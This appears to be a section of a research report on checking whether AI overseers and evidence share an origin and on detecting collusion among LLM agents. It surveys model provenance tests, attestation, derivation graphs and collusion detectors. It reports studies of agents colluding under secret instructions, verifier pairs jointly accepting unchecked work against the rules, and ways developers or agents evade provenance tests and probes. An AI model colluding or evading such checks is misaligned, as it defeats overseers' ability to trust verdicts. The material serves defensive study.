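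News articles are a more realistic test than stock text. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English articles by how many five-word sequences they shared, and linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 82% depended on a common source, such as a news agency or a shared owner. The rest had only standard text in common, such as login notices. Removing such text raised the share that depended on a common source to 97%.

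The comparison also found 92% of reprints that the researchers had lightly edited, but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. For the rewrites, Metales and colleagues used a different test. It lists the names, dates, numbers and quotations in the later article, and treats that article as a copy if less than 40% of them are missing from the earlier one.

| Later article | Share identified as copies |
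|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 74% |
| Ordinary news article from the same source | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The test identified few of the ordinary articles that shared a source, because journalists who rework an agency story or press release usually add new names and figures. The researchers had also chosen these articles because they shared little text with the earlier ones, which made them harder to identify.

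On these ordinary articles, a positive result multiplies the odds of a shared source by about 17, while a negative result reduces them by only about a sixth. The factor of 17 is rough because it depends on a single false alarm among 100 independent pairs.

Even so, the test could protect a language model judging claims. Metales and colleagues inserted invented and true claims into 15,084 real articles. phi4 accepted 67% of false claims spread through rewrites when it received every report. When it received only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 14%, or 34% if the rewrites contained invented details. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points.

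An attacker can create a second apparent source if just one copy escapes detection. If the test missed each rewrite independently with probability 0.09, at least one of ten would escape 61% of the time. The actual misses were concentrated on a few articles, so only three of the 20 sets of ten phi4 rewrites had any escapes. Grouping gave no protection when two sources agreed on a false claim without copying each other.

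### Language models that recognise a shared source and still count it twice

Many systems use a language model to combine reports. The model must both notice when reports share a source and take that into account. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately on medical papers. One clinical trial often yields several papers, which may support the same conclusion but are based on the same patients.

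One test used the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. GPT-5.5 started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE and had to decide which of two other papers came from an independent trial. One was a later analysis of STRIVE, and the other reported a separate trial, ARISE. The model chose correctly in all ten attempts and did equally well on two other medical claims. But when it had to combine the evidence in separate calls, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts on each claim.

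On each of two further claims, the model made this error in four out of five attempts without an explicit instruction to group papers by trial, and in none with it. The results cover only a few medical topics, and repeated attempts on the same topic are not independent tests. Results for other models were mixed.

Smaller models may ignore a statement that several reports share a source. Metales and colleagues gave models 80 false claims about invented people. phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. It still accepted 82% when told in the prompt that all three were reprints of one agency story.

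With the same explanation, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, down from 76% without it. But it also rejected every true claim about invented people, even though it had accepted most claims after a single report with no explanation. It seems to have treated the explanation as a warning rather than a reason to count the three reports as one. Without the explanation, rewording the reports raised its acceptance of false claims from 76% to 100%.

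*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models give exact repetitions much less weight than new messages. It also found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing authenticates the claim. A system that passes on such claims without checking them therefore lets the author of a report influence how much weight that report gets.

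## How can the origin of a model, an agent or a report be checked?

A system can test whether two models descend from the same weights, require proof of which program an agent runs, and record which documents went into each report. Each check covers a different kind of origin. An agent can prove exactly which program it runs even if that program forwards every question to an unidentified model, and agents that use unrelated models may all have read the same document.

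Tests of a model's origin are the most developed of these checks. Tests that use the model's weights have identified fine-tuned copies almost without error. The better tests that use only outputs miss between a tenth and a fifth of related models. Few tests of either kind can detect when a developer trained a model on another model's answers. Proofs about programs and records of evidence depend less on statistics and more on who signs them.

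### Comparing the weights of two models

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, while fine-tuning starts with the weights of an existing model. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this difference to test whether two models are related. Their null hypothesis, the assumption the test can reject, is that the models started from independent random numbers.

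Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. If two models started independently, unit 1 of one has no more in common with unit 1 of the other than with unit 500. If one model descends from the other, each unit still resembles the unit in the same position. The test works as follows:

1. Take the weights leading into the hidden units of the same layer in both models.
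2. Compare every unit in one model with every unit in the other, and find the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity.
3. Calculate the rank correlation *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/[*h*(*h*² − 1)], where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between a unit and its match.
4. Convert *r* to a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the null hypothesis is true.
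5. Combine the p-values from all *L* layers by comparing −2Σ log *p* with a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test gave negligible p-values for all 69. One related model was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third as many as in its original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is related to Meta's Llama 2, so grouping these two models by developer would have wrongly separated them.

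The test detects shared weights but not shared training data. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data, starting from different random numbers, the test correctly found no relation. Judges trained this way could still make many of the same mistakes.

A dishonest developer can defeat the basic test by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning. A stronger version matches the two models' hidden units twice, using two sets of weights that the developer would have to reorder together, and checks whether the matchings agree. It recognised every related pair of models, even after the researchers retrained one layer from scratch. It has no mathematically guaranteed error rate, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like those of a valid test.

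### Merged models and similar activity

Developers also merge models by averaging their weights, often in unequal shares. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, estimate these shares from a small sample of weights. Their tool reads the same positions in every model, so the sample *y* from a merged model is roughly the same weighted average of its parents' samples:

*y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …, with shares α that add up to 1

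The parents usually descend from one base model, so their weights are nearly identical and their shares in the merge are hard to separate. The tool therefore subtracts the base model's sample from all the others and fits only the changes that fine-tuning made. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. A merged model belongs to several lineages, so a system that puts each overseer in only one group will miss some of these relations.

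The tool can mistake an ordinary fine-tuned model for a merge, because adding a second parent nearly always improves the fit a little. An exact merge scores near 1, a merge with later fine-tuning about 0.4, and a model with only one of the suggested parents about 0.25. The tool reports a merge at scores of 0.30 or higher, only about 0.05 above the score for a model with one parent.

In a test of ordinary descent, it identified all 13 true parents and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. Such tools are useful because the available labels are poor. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

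A similarity score between two models is hard to interpret without scores for unrelated models. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. That was high compared with the correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's.

Methods that compare activity inside models as they process text have the same problem. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) tested six methods on 56 models, using up to 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. At the standard cutoff, three older methods based on internal activity recognised every related pair, but they also labelled 71%, 98% and 100% of the unrelated pairs as related. A system that grouped overseers by these methods would put nearly all of them together.

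Part of the reason is a flaw in the usual similarity measure, which gave a score of 0.976 to two sets of random numbers. But after the researchers corrected the flaw, unrelated models still scored 0.69 on average, compared with 0.46 when they replaced the trained weights with random ones. Training seems to make models' internal activity more alike.

Tang and colleagues instead measure how strongly each layer changes the model's internal state. Their method made no errors on the 56 models, and its scores stayed close to 1 for six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. This evidence comes from the method's designers, so other researchers should repeat the test before anyone uses the method to group overseers.

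### Testing from outputs

An overseer behind a commercial interface doesn't reveal its weights or internal activity. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only its answers:

1. Write *T* short random prompts with continuations that are hard to guess.
2. Record the first token that each model produces after each prompt.
3. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with its possible parent.
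4. Calculate μᵢ, the share on which the suspect agrees with each control model *i*, which is not its ancestor.
5. For each control, test the null hypothesis that μ is no greater than μᵢ. Conclude that the suspect descends from the parent only if every test rejects its null hypothesis, after a correction for running several tests.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%. The difference is four standard errors, which is strong evidence. With 300 prompts, the same percentages would differ by only 1.3 standard errors, which is not statistically significant.

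A positive result shows only that the suspect resembles the possible parent more than it resembles any control. That resemblance could come from descent, but it could also come from similar training data. On over 600 models, with 3,000 prompts each, 90–95% of the relations the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones. With more prompts, it found more of the real relations but also reported more false ones, because it began to detect weak similarities between unrelated models.

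The choice of controls matters even more. On the more varied of two collections, fewer than 10% of the claims were correct when the researchers chose four controls at random. A specialised judge needs controls with the same speciality, such as other medical models for a medical judge.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, found that Nikolić and colleagues' method can fail when the prompts have different formats. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.988 overall when every model received plain text. It scored 0.461 when the possible parent was a base model, which has had no training in following instructions, and received plain text while most suspects received a chat format. It scored 0.722 when the possible parent was an instruction-trained model that also received the chat format. A public overseer usually has hidden instructions and a fixed chat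 format, so the lower scores may be closer to the method's performance in practice.

Stemma tests whether a suspect model shares a source model's unusual mistakes. It finds multiple-choice questions to which the source gives the same wrong answer however the options are ordered, and to which an unrelated model seldom gives that answer. The suspect model then answers 40 of these questions, with the options in four different orders. In one example, a related model gave the source's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model gave it to 10.

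Stemma recognised 87.8% of the related pairs among 56 models, using a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs. The rate was 93.5% in another test with varied instructions, role-play and document retrieval. But building the questions requires the source model's token probabilities, which a company may not publish. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the suspect isn't trying to evade the test. The questions come from a public collection, so a dishonest developer could train the model to answer them differently.

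A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for a large registry. One hundred overseers form 4,950 pairs. If all the overseers were unrelated, the test would falsely link about 50 pairs, so each overseer would be linked to about one other on average. A system that merged every linked pair could chain many unrelated overseers into one group.

A model can also have several ancestors, such as a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) look for all of them. They test the hypothesis that every candidate is equally distant from the suspect model. If the test rejects it, they move the closest candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. In a benchmark drawn from 455 models, where two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 entries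 on average.

A theorem shows that the method's list includes every ancestor with a chosen probability, but only as the number of prompts grows without limit. With a fixed number of prompts, the chosen error rate directly limits false additions to the list, not missed ancestors. The benchmark consists of chains of successive fine-tuning and similar changes, so the 96% doesn't show how well the method would find the parents of a merged model.

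### Testing from the order of training data

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that a suspect model is independent of a developer's training run. The test relies on the random order in which the developer presents training examples. Models memorize later examples slightly better than earlier ones, and their descendants inherit this pattern. The test statistic is the rank correlation between an example's position in the training order and the probability that the suspect assigns to its text. To reduce noise, the researchers usually divide this probability by the one from an unrelated model.

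Because the order was random, an unrelated model should not systematically favour later examples, whatever data it learned from. The test therefore avoids the main weakness of comparing answers. The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can reveal it. With *n* examples and a correlation *r*, the result is about *r*√*n* standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.01 over 250,000 examples gives five standard errors and a p-value of about 3 in 10 million.

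Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models made by fine-tuning models from Pythia and OLMo, two open research families, or by averaging fine-tuned versions. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The three Pythia derivatives with the weakest results had escaped detection but had also become much worse at predicting text. The test also showed that a popular Pythia model had almost certainly been trained on a different version of the data than its documentation states.

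The test requires the developer to disclose at least part of the ordered training data, which few companies do. It also needs many queries, up to five million tokens per model in the main comparison. Identifying a model from its published reports alone is harder, and a few short reviews will rarely be enough. One method needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed only 320 tokens in an experiment with tiny models, but it involves retraining several copies of the original model on reshuffled data. It also stopped working well after fine-tuning on the equivalent of 1% of the model's original training data.

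### Models that learned from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. A student that starts from its own random weights has none of the teacher's weights, but it may still learn the teacher's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues count such models as independent by definition, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no test of weights can detect distillation.

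Some benchmarks make detection of distillation look better than it is. The "distilled" models in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark are existing models that developers trained further on a teacher's answers. For example, the benchmark places a Mistral model that learned from a DeepSeek model in the Mistral family, so a method can classify it correctly without identifying its teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) treats identifying the teacher as a separate problem and tries to solve it using text from the student and possible teachers.

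Two other approaches use extra information about the student. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a model with an earlier version of itself to find which teacher best explains the change. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, describes an audit based on a teacher's query logs. The teacher's owner identifies questions that the suspect model's developer sent it, and the auditor tests whether the suspect model learned from the answers.

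Owners can also plant a watermark in advance, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), students learned the pattern from their teachers' text. The detector flagged 79% and 81% of the texts by students of two watermarked teachers, but 1.3–1.4% of those by students of unmarked teachers. Many planted marks don't survive distillation, however. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports that its own mark passed to students, while five others failed in every distillation test. Neither approach helps if the owner released the teacher without a mark.

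*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports perfect results from outputs alone after merging Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-1.7B in various shares. Zhang and colleagues list the second model as an instruction-tuned version of the first, so every mixture descended entirely from the model the test was meant to detect. A merge with an unrelated model would be a harder test.

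### Why a shared base model matters

When two models share a base, one model's traits can pass to the other through data that seem unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on what remained. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different bases.

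They also proved that if student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. This helps explain what they found. The effect may be fragile in practice. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that paraphrasing the prompts alone usually suppressed it.

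A judge trained on another judge's verdicts may pick up that judge's preferences if both have the same base model, even if every verdict that looks biased is removed first. A record of lineage should therefore include both the base model and the source of any later training data.

### Which program ran, and for whom

A model test identifies the model that answered the test questions, but an operator could switch to another model afterwards. Attestation ties a statement about the program to a particular run. In the hardware version, a chip makes the statement:

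1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When a program loads, the chip calculates its hash, which changes completely if anyone alters the program.
3. The party checking the program sends a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number together.
5. The checking party verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected program.

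The checking party must trust the manufacturer, the chip's resistance to tampering, and whoever published the expected hash.

BAID, the system by Lin and colleagues, replaces the chip's signature with a zero-knowledge proof that the registered program produced the stated output from the stated inputs. A verifier still has to trust the proof software and the institution that checked the user's identity, but not the chip or the operator's account of the run. The user signs a credential that specifies what the agent may do.

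Lin and colleagues argue that an ordinary signature is too weak for this purpose. It shows that someone had the agent's key, but not who operated the agent or which code ran. If the program sends questions to a language model on another company's server, a proof of which program ran doesn't show which model wrote the replies, because it treats them as inputs. That company would have to attest to its own model.

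Attestation also can't show whether one model descends from another. Changing a single weight gives a model a new hash, so the hashes of two nearly identical judges look as different as those of two unrelated ones. A system would also need a trusted list of which hashes belong to which lineage, or a descent test to run on the attested models.

A signed log records what an agent did over time. The operator or an independent gateway signs each entry, which contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. But the signer can leave out an action, record a false one, or show different logs to different people. The log is more convincing if a separate party controls the gateway and regularly publishes the latest hash, since the operator then can't quietly replace the history.

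### Which evidence a report used

Neither a model test nor an attestation reveals whether two overseers read the same document. For that, the system needs a derivation graph, a record that links each report to its inputs. In a content-addressed record, each item's hash serves as its name. Suppose four reviewers approve a code change:

1. The system receives a test log with the hash 9f3a and stores it under that name.
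2. Reviewer 1 receives 9f3a and writes a summary. The system stores the summary as 51c8 and signs a record that its input was 9f3a.
3. Reviewer 2 receives only 51c8 and writes an endorsement, which the system stores as c07e with the input 51c8.
4. Reviewer 3 reads the source code, and Reviewer 4 reads the test log directly. The system records both in the same way.
5. To trace the endorsement, the system follows c07e to 51c8 and then to 9f3a. The log has no earlier input on record, so it is the evidence root.

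| Report | Recorded input | Evidence root |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1's summary | Test log | Test log |
| Reviewer 2's endorsement | Reviewer 1's summary | Test log |
| Reviewer 3's review | Source code | Source code |
| Reviewer 4's summary | Test log | Test log |

The four approvals have two roots. The graph also shows what each reviewer read, which a list of roots would omit. Reviewer 2 saw only the first summary, so the endorsement adds nothing to that summary except information already in Reviewer 2's model. Reviewer 4 read the log itself and could have caught a mistake that Reviewer 1 made. Bara similarly distinguishes a list of roots, which identifies shared ancestry, from a graph, which can also establish that a report derives only from reports the system already has. Neither the list nor the graph shows how strongly the reviewers' reading errors depend on one another.

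If someone edits the log, its hash no longer matches the record. Harmless changes alter the hash too, so the system will count two copies of one log with different timestamps as two roots unless it also compares their contents. It would likewise count two news articles based on one press release as two roots if the release itself never entered the system.

The record is also less reliable if the agent writes it, because the agent can leave out a source or add one it never read. It is safer for the system to record each document as it delivers it, and to block the agent's other routes to information. Even then, the record doesn't show which documents influenced the agent's verdict or what the model remembers from training.

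### Requirements and errors of each check

| Check | What it needs | What a positive result shows | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hidden units | Weights of both models | The models share starting weights | Reordering defeats the basic version; ignores distillation |
| Estimating shares in a merge | Weight samples from the model and its possible parents | Which parents contributed, and how much | Can mistake a fine-tuned model for a merge; misses parents not in the database |
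| Comparing internal activity | Access to the layers of both running models | The models process text similarly | Three older methods flagged 71–100% of unrelated pairs |
| Comparing next tokens | Outputs and suitable controls | The suspect is closer to the possible parent than to any control | Misses 10–20%; 5–10% of claims are wrong; near chance if prompt formats differ |
| Comparing unusual mistakes | The source's token probabilities and the suspect's answers | The suspect repeats the source's rare errors | Misses 12% at a 1% false-alarm rate; open to evasion |
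| Correlation with training order | The developer's ordered data and many queries | The suspect depends on that training run | Weaker evidence for six of over 40 models |
| Planted watermark | Preparation before release | The text probably comes from the marked model or its student | Misses about 20% of students' texts; flags 1.3–1.4% of controls |
| Attestation | A known hash and a trusted chip or proof system | A particular program ran | Doesn't identify a remote model; near-copies look unrelated |
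| Signed log | A trustworthy signer, ideally with outside witnesses | Nobody has altered the recorded history | False or missing entries |
| Derivation graph | Control over what agents receive | Which documents reached each agent | Splits altered copies; misses unrecorded sources |

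## How can collusion be told apart from honest agreement?

Matching verdicts can't establish collusion, because accurate raters also agree with one another, and so do raters with the same blind spots. Separating these cases requires either knowing some of the right answers or changing something that affects colluders but not honest raters, such as what they stand to gain. Some detectors for collusion among language-model agents score almost perfectly on their own benchmarks, but they mostly identify agents that were told to collude, whether or not the agents did so.

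Collusion here means coordination to influence a result. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, under which the members of a group collude if they have communicated, directly or indirectly, and then all take an action that harms someone else. Ideally, Rose and colleagues would also require that the agents would have acted differently without the communication, but they drop this condition because checking it means rerunning events without the messages, which is often impossible. Under either definition, two judges that run on the same model and have no contact are not colluding, however often they are both wrong about the same case.

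### Two raters who share 60 mistakes

Suppose two raters judge the same 1,000 items and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second rater will be wrong on about 10% of the first rater's mistakes, so both will be wrong on about 10 items. Suppose both are in fact wrong on 60. The correlation of their errors is then

ρ = (0.06 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56

Chance can't explain 60 shared mistakes. For independent raters, the number of shared mistakes has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so 60 is more than 17 standard deviations above the expected number. The errors must have a common cause, but that cause need not be a plan to collude.

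Hard items alone can produce the same figures. Suppose 167 of the 1,000 items are hard, and each rater independently gets 60% of those wrong and all the others right. Each rater then makes about 100 mistakes, and both are wrong on about 60 items (0.6 × 0.6 × 167).

Other raters' results on the same items can test whether difficulty explains the pair's shared mistakes. If unrelated raters also miss the hard items about 60% of the time, difficulty is enough to explain them. If unrelated raters get most of those items right, the pair shares something the others lack, which could be an agreement to collude but could also be a model or a document.

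A low correlation doesn't rule out collusion either. Suppose two otherwise independent raters agree to give false verdicts on just five items that they would have judged correctly. Each is now wrong on 105 items, and both are wrong on about 15, when 11 would be expected by chance. The correlation between their errors is 0.04, far lower than for the honest pair above.

### Test items and random assignment

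A system can mix test items with known answers in with the real ones. Accurate raters will agree on the right answers to the test items, while raters with a common blind spot will sometimes agree on wrong ones. The method assumes that the stored answers are correct and that raters can't tell test items from real ones. Even then, colluders who lie only about the items that matter to them will pass as accurate.

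Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, use graded answers to decide how much to trust each agent. In their main tests, three of five agents had instructions to insert subtle errors. After each question, a separate model graded the team's answer from −1 to 1, and the system updated each agent's credibility:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × grade)

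Here η is a learning rate, and the contribution is the agent's share of responsibility for the answer. A team of Qwen2.5 agents scored 75.5% on school mathematics problems when it took credibility into account and 65% when it did not. The method usually helped, but in one setting it lowered accuracy by 7 points.

Credibility scoring penalises colluders and incompetent agents alike, and it reacts slowly when an agent builds trust before betraying it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and equal contributions from five agents, 20 good answers raise an agent's credibility from 0.50 to 0.74. One betrayal then lowers it only to 0.73.

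The scheme also depends on a grader that the raters don't control. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, argues that reliable verification needs a check whose errors are less correlated with the agents' errors. It recommends a test that runs the code, a measurement that the agents haven't seen, or a person with access to the right answer.

Random assignment makes collusion harder instead of detecting it directly. Suppose ten of 1,000 reviewers form a ring, and the system draws three reviewers at random for each item. An item from one member has a 2.7% chance of reaching at least one of the other nine. For the same ring in a pool of 10,000, the chance is about 0.27%. This protection assumes the ring is a small part of the pool and can't influence the draw. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), a study of academic peer review, finds that letting reviewers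 bid for papers removes the protection that random assignment gains from a growing pool.

Random assignment also makes favouritism measurable. If raters are assigned purely at random and group members persistently score one another's items differently than outsiders do, the difference must come from the raters. Random assignment doesn't help against shared blind spots, though, because panels drawn from a pool of related models will also be made up of related models.

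### Removing the stake

Raters who collude for gain should favour one another more when they have something to gain. Suppose two reviewers approve 95% of the code changes from one firm and 60% of the changes from other firms, while unrelated reviewers approve 65% of the firm's changes and 60% of the rest. The firm's changes seem slightly better than average, which accounts for 5 points of the pair's 35-point gap. The other 30 points need another explanation, such as a hidden interest in the firm.

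This comparison requires knowing which items the suspects have a stake in. A test that removes the stake also assumes that colluders will stop when they no longer gain. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested that assumption on pairs of agents that check each other's work. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log. But messages are limited to 200 characters and the logs are thousands of characters long, so an agent that obeys the rules must always reject. A reward for correct verdicts tempts the agents to accept a summary instead.

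Cahyono calls an episode collusive if both agents accept. Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under various conditions, with 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
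| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Comparing suspects with similar raters who never had a stake is a better test for collusion than removing the reward and watching for a change. An investigator who removed the reward from the DeepSeek pairs would see no change, and might wrongly conclude that the reward had nothing to do with their agreement. Comparing them with pairs that never had a reward reveals its effect.

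An investigator can also erase the agents' memory, which isn't possible with people. Collusion that depends on an arrangement the agents remember should then stop, while errors caused by a blind spot in the model itself should continue. But the investigator must control the agents, and the test won't expose an operator who gives them the same dishonest instructions every time.

Most of Cahyono's pairs may not have colluded in the ordinary sense, since only nine of the 45 histories began with an explicit agreement. In the others, the agents came to relax an impossible rule without agreeing to. Agents with a collusive history had learned to accept summaries, but they rarely approved work they could see was bad. When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty work, they accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases.

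Colluders may also reveal themselves by challenging others less. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents played the bluffing game Liar's Bar with and without tools for colluding. With the tools active, colluders challenged other players' claims less often but bluffed at about the same rate. On a review panel, the equivalent sign would be fewer objections to a partner's work rather than more false statements.

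### Who rates whom, and when

Social media researchers look for coordinated accounts by comparing what the accounts do. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, list the traces these researchers use, which include shared links, reposts, sequences of hashtags and times of activity. The same approach works for raters:

1. List the agents that each rater has rated.
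2. Give each rated agent a weight of log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of raters and *n* is how many of them have rated that agent.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of weighted lists. It is 0 if the raters have no agents in common and 1 if their lists are the same.
4. Link the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and look for tightly connected groups.

The weights matter because many strangers will rate the same popular agent. Among 1,000 raters, an agent that 500 of them have rated gets a weight of 0.7, while an agent that only two have rated gets 6.2. The similarity calculation multiplies the two raters' weights, so sharing the obscure agent counts about 80 times as much as sharing the popular one. The system can compare timing by listing the minutes in which each rater was active instead of the agents it rated. It can also link raters by payments, as the ERC-8004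 study did with first funders.

Who rates whom is a further clue. Suppose each of 1,000 raters rates ten others at random. Any five of them will give one another 0.2 ratings on average, so a group of five who have all rated one another, for a total of 20 ratings, stands out. But five firms that do business together every day would produce the same pattern.

These methods assume that independent raters seldom choose the same obscure targets at the same moments. This is often false for automated overseers. For example, reviewing agents that start whenever a code change arrives will all respond within minutes. The methods also need a threshold, but Berriaud and colleagues argue that no threshold reliably separates duplicate messages from independent ones, because generative AI can produce every degree of similarity in between. One method they cite raises the threshold gradually and records which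 groups remain. Because of these weaknesses, graphs are most useful for deciding which raters to test in other ways.

### Paying raters for informative agreement

Peer prediction gives raters a reason to be honest even when nobody knows the right answers. A plain bonus for agreement would fail, because raters could earn it by approving everything. Peer prediction instead pays a rater according to how much its answer helps to predict another rater's answer:

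score = log *P*(other's answer | rater's answer) − log *P*(other's answer)

Suppose code changes are equally likely to be good or bad, and honest raters are right 80% of the time. Two honest raters then agree on 68% of changes (0.8² + 0.2²). The system scores each agreement as log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 and each disagreement as log(0.32/0.5) = −0.45, so an honest rater averages 0.066 per change. A rater that approves everything agrees with an honest one half the time and averages −0.069 per change.

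The system also rewards copying. Two raters who copy each other always agree, so each earns 0.31 per change, more than four times as much as an honest rater. Honest raters who share the same blind spots earn extra too.

Scoring each rater against randomly drawn peers works against small groups, because a copier is seldom scored against its partner. But the members of a large ring could all give the same answer, the opposite of what one of them believes. They would then always agree with one another and agree with honest raters 32% of the time. With the payments above, ring members earn more than honest raters once the ring makes up about 35% of a large pool, so collusion can pay better than honesty even when most raters are honest.

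In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to language models, using a small "expert" model to estimate the probabilities. They prove that if everyone has the same prior beliefs about how the answers are related, no rater gains by lying while the others are honest. With a large and diverse pool, this holds approximately even if prior beliefs differ. They acknowledge that the theorems cover a rater who deceives alone, not a group that colludes.

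Qiu and colleagues also answer the objection that peer prediction only rewards similarity to an honest majority. In further experiments, the scores could still identify deception when participants came from different model families or when equal numbers were honest and deceptive. But the result depends on the expert. In a test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an expert based on Mistral 7B penalised a single deceiver but rewarded the deceivers when there were two or three. A much smaller expert favoured honesty when two of the four were deceptive and gave mixed results with three. They suggest that a weak expert does better because it can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on what the participants report.

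Even this test understates the problem, because the deceivers were told to mislead but had no common story. The method's reliability also varies by subject. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Rating agents by these scores in general knowledge could therefore reward the less accurate ones.

### Detecting collusion among language-model agents

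Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small classifier that looks for patterns associated with collusion. They often report its performance as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen case of collusion higher than a randomly chosen honest case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Rose and colleagues ran committees of four agents on 50 decisions. In half of the runs, some members had secret instructions to push for a particular outcome. Probes separated these runs from honest ones with an AUROC of 1.00. But on six new kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That figure is rough, because 36 honest runs are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%.

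Every colluder in these tests had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) checked this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, using 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. Some agents received the same instruction as the colluders plus a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe built by Rose and colleagues' method did not distinguish refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Another published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt, flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of agents with no special instruction.

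Mohsin and Rahman also trained a stronger probe, with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, until they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text that the model processed and its AUROC fell to 0.61. This test may be slightly unfair, because the probe was not trained on such input. But the probe also flagged 59% of the discussions in which the would-be colluders never acted on the instruction.

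The following results are for 1,000 attempts at collusion in committees, measured before the vote, with a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Detector | Evidence | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier of public positions | Which option each member argued for | 5% |
| Probe built by the published method | Internal activity | 6% |
| Word classifier | Public messages | 20% |
| Better of two language-model judges | Public messages | 25% |
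| Probe trained on free choices | Internal activity | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers | Internal activity | 86% |

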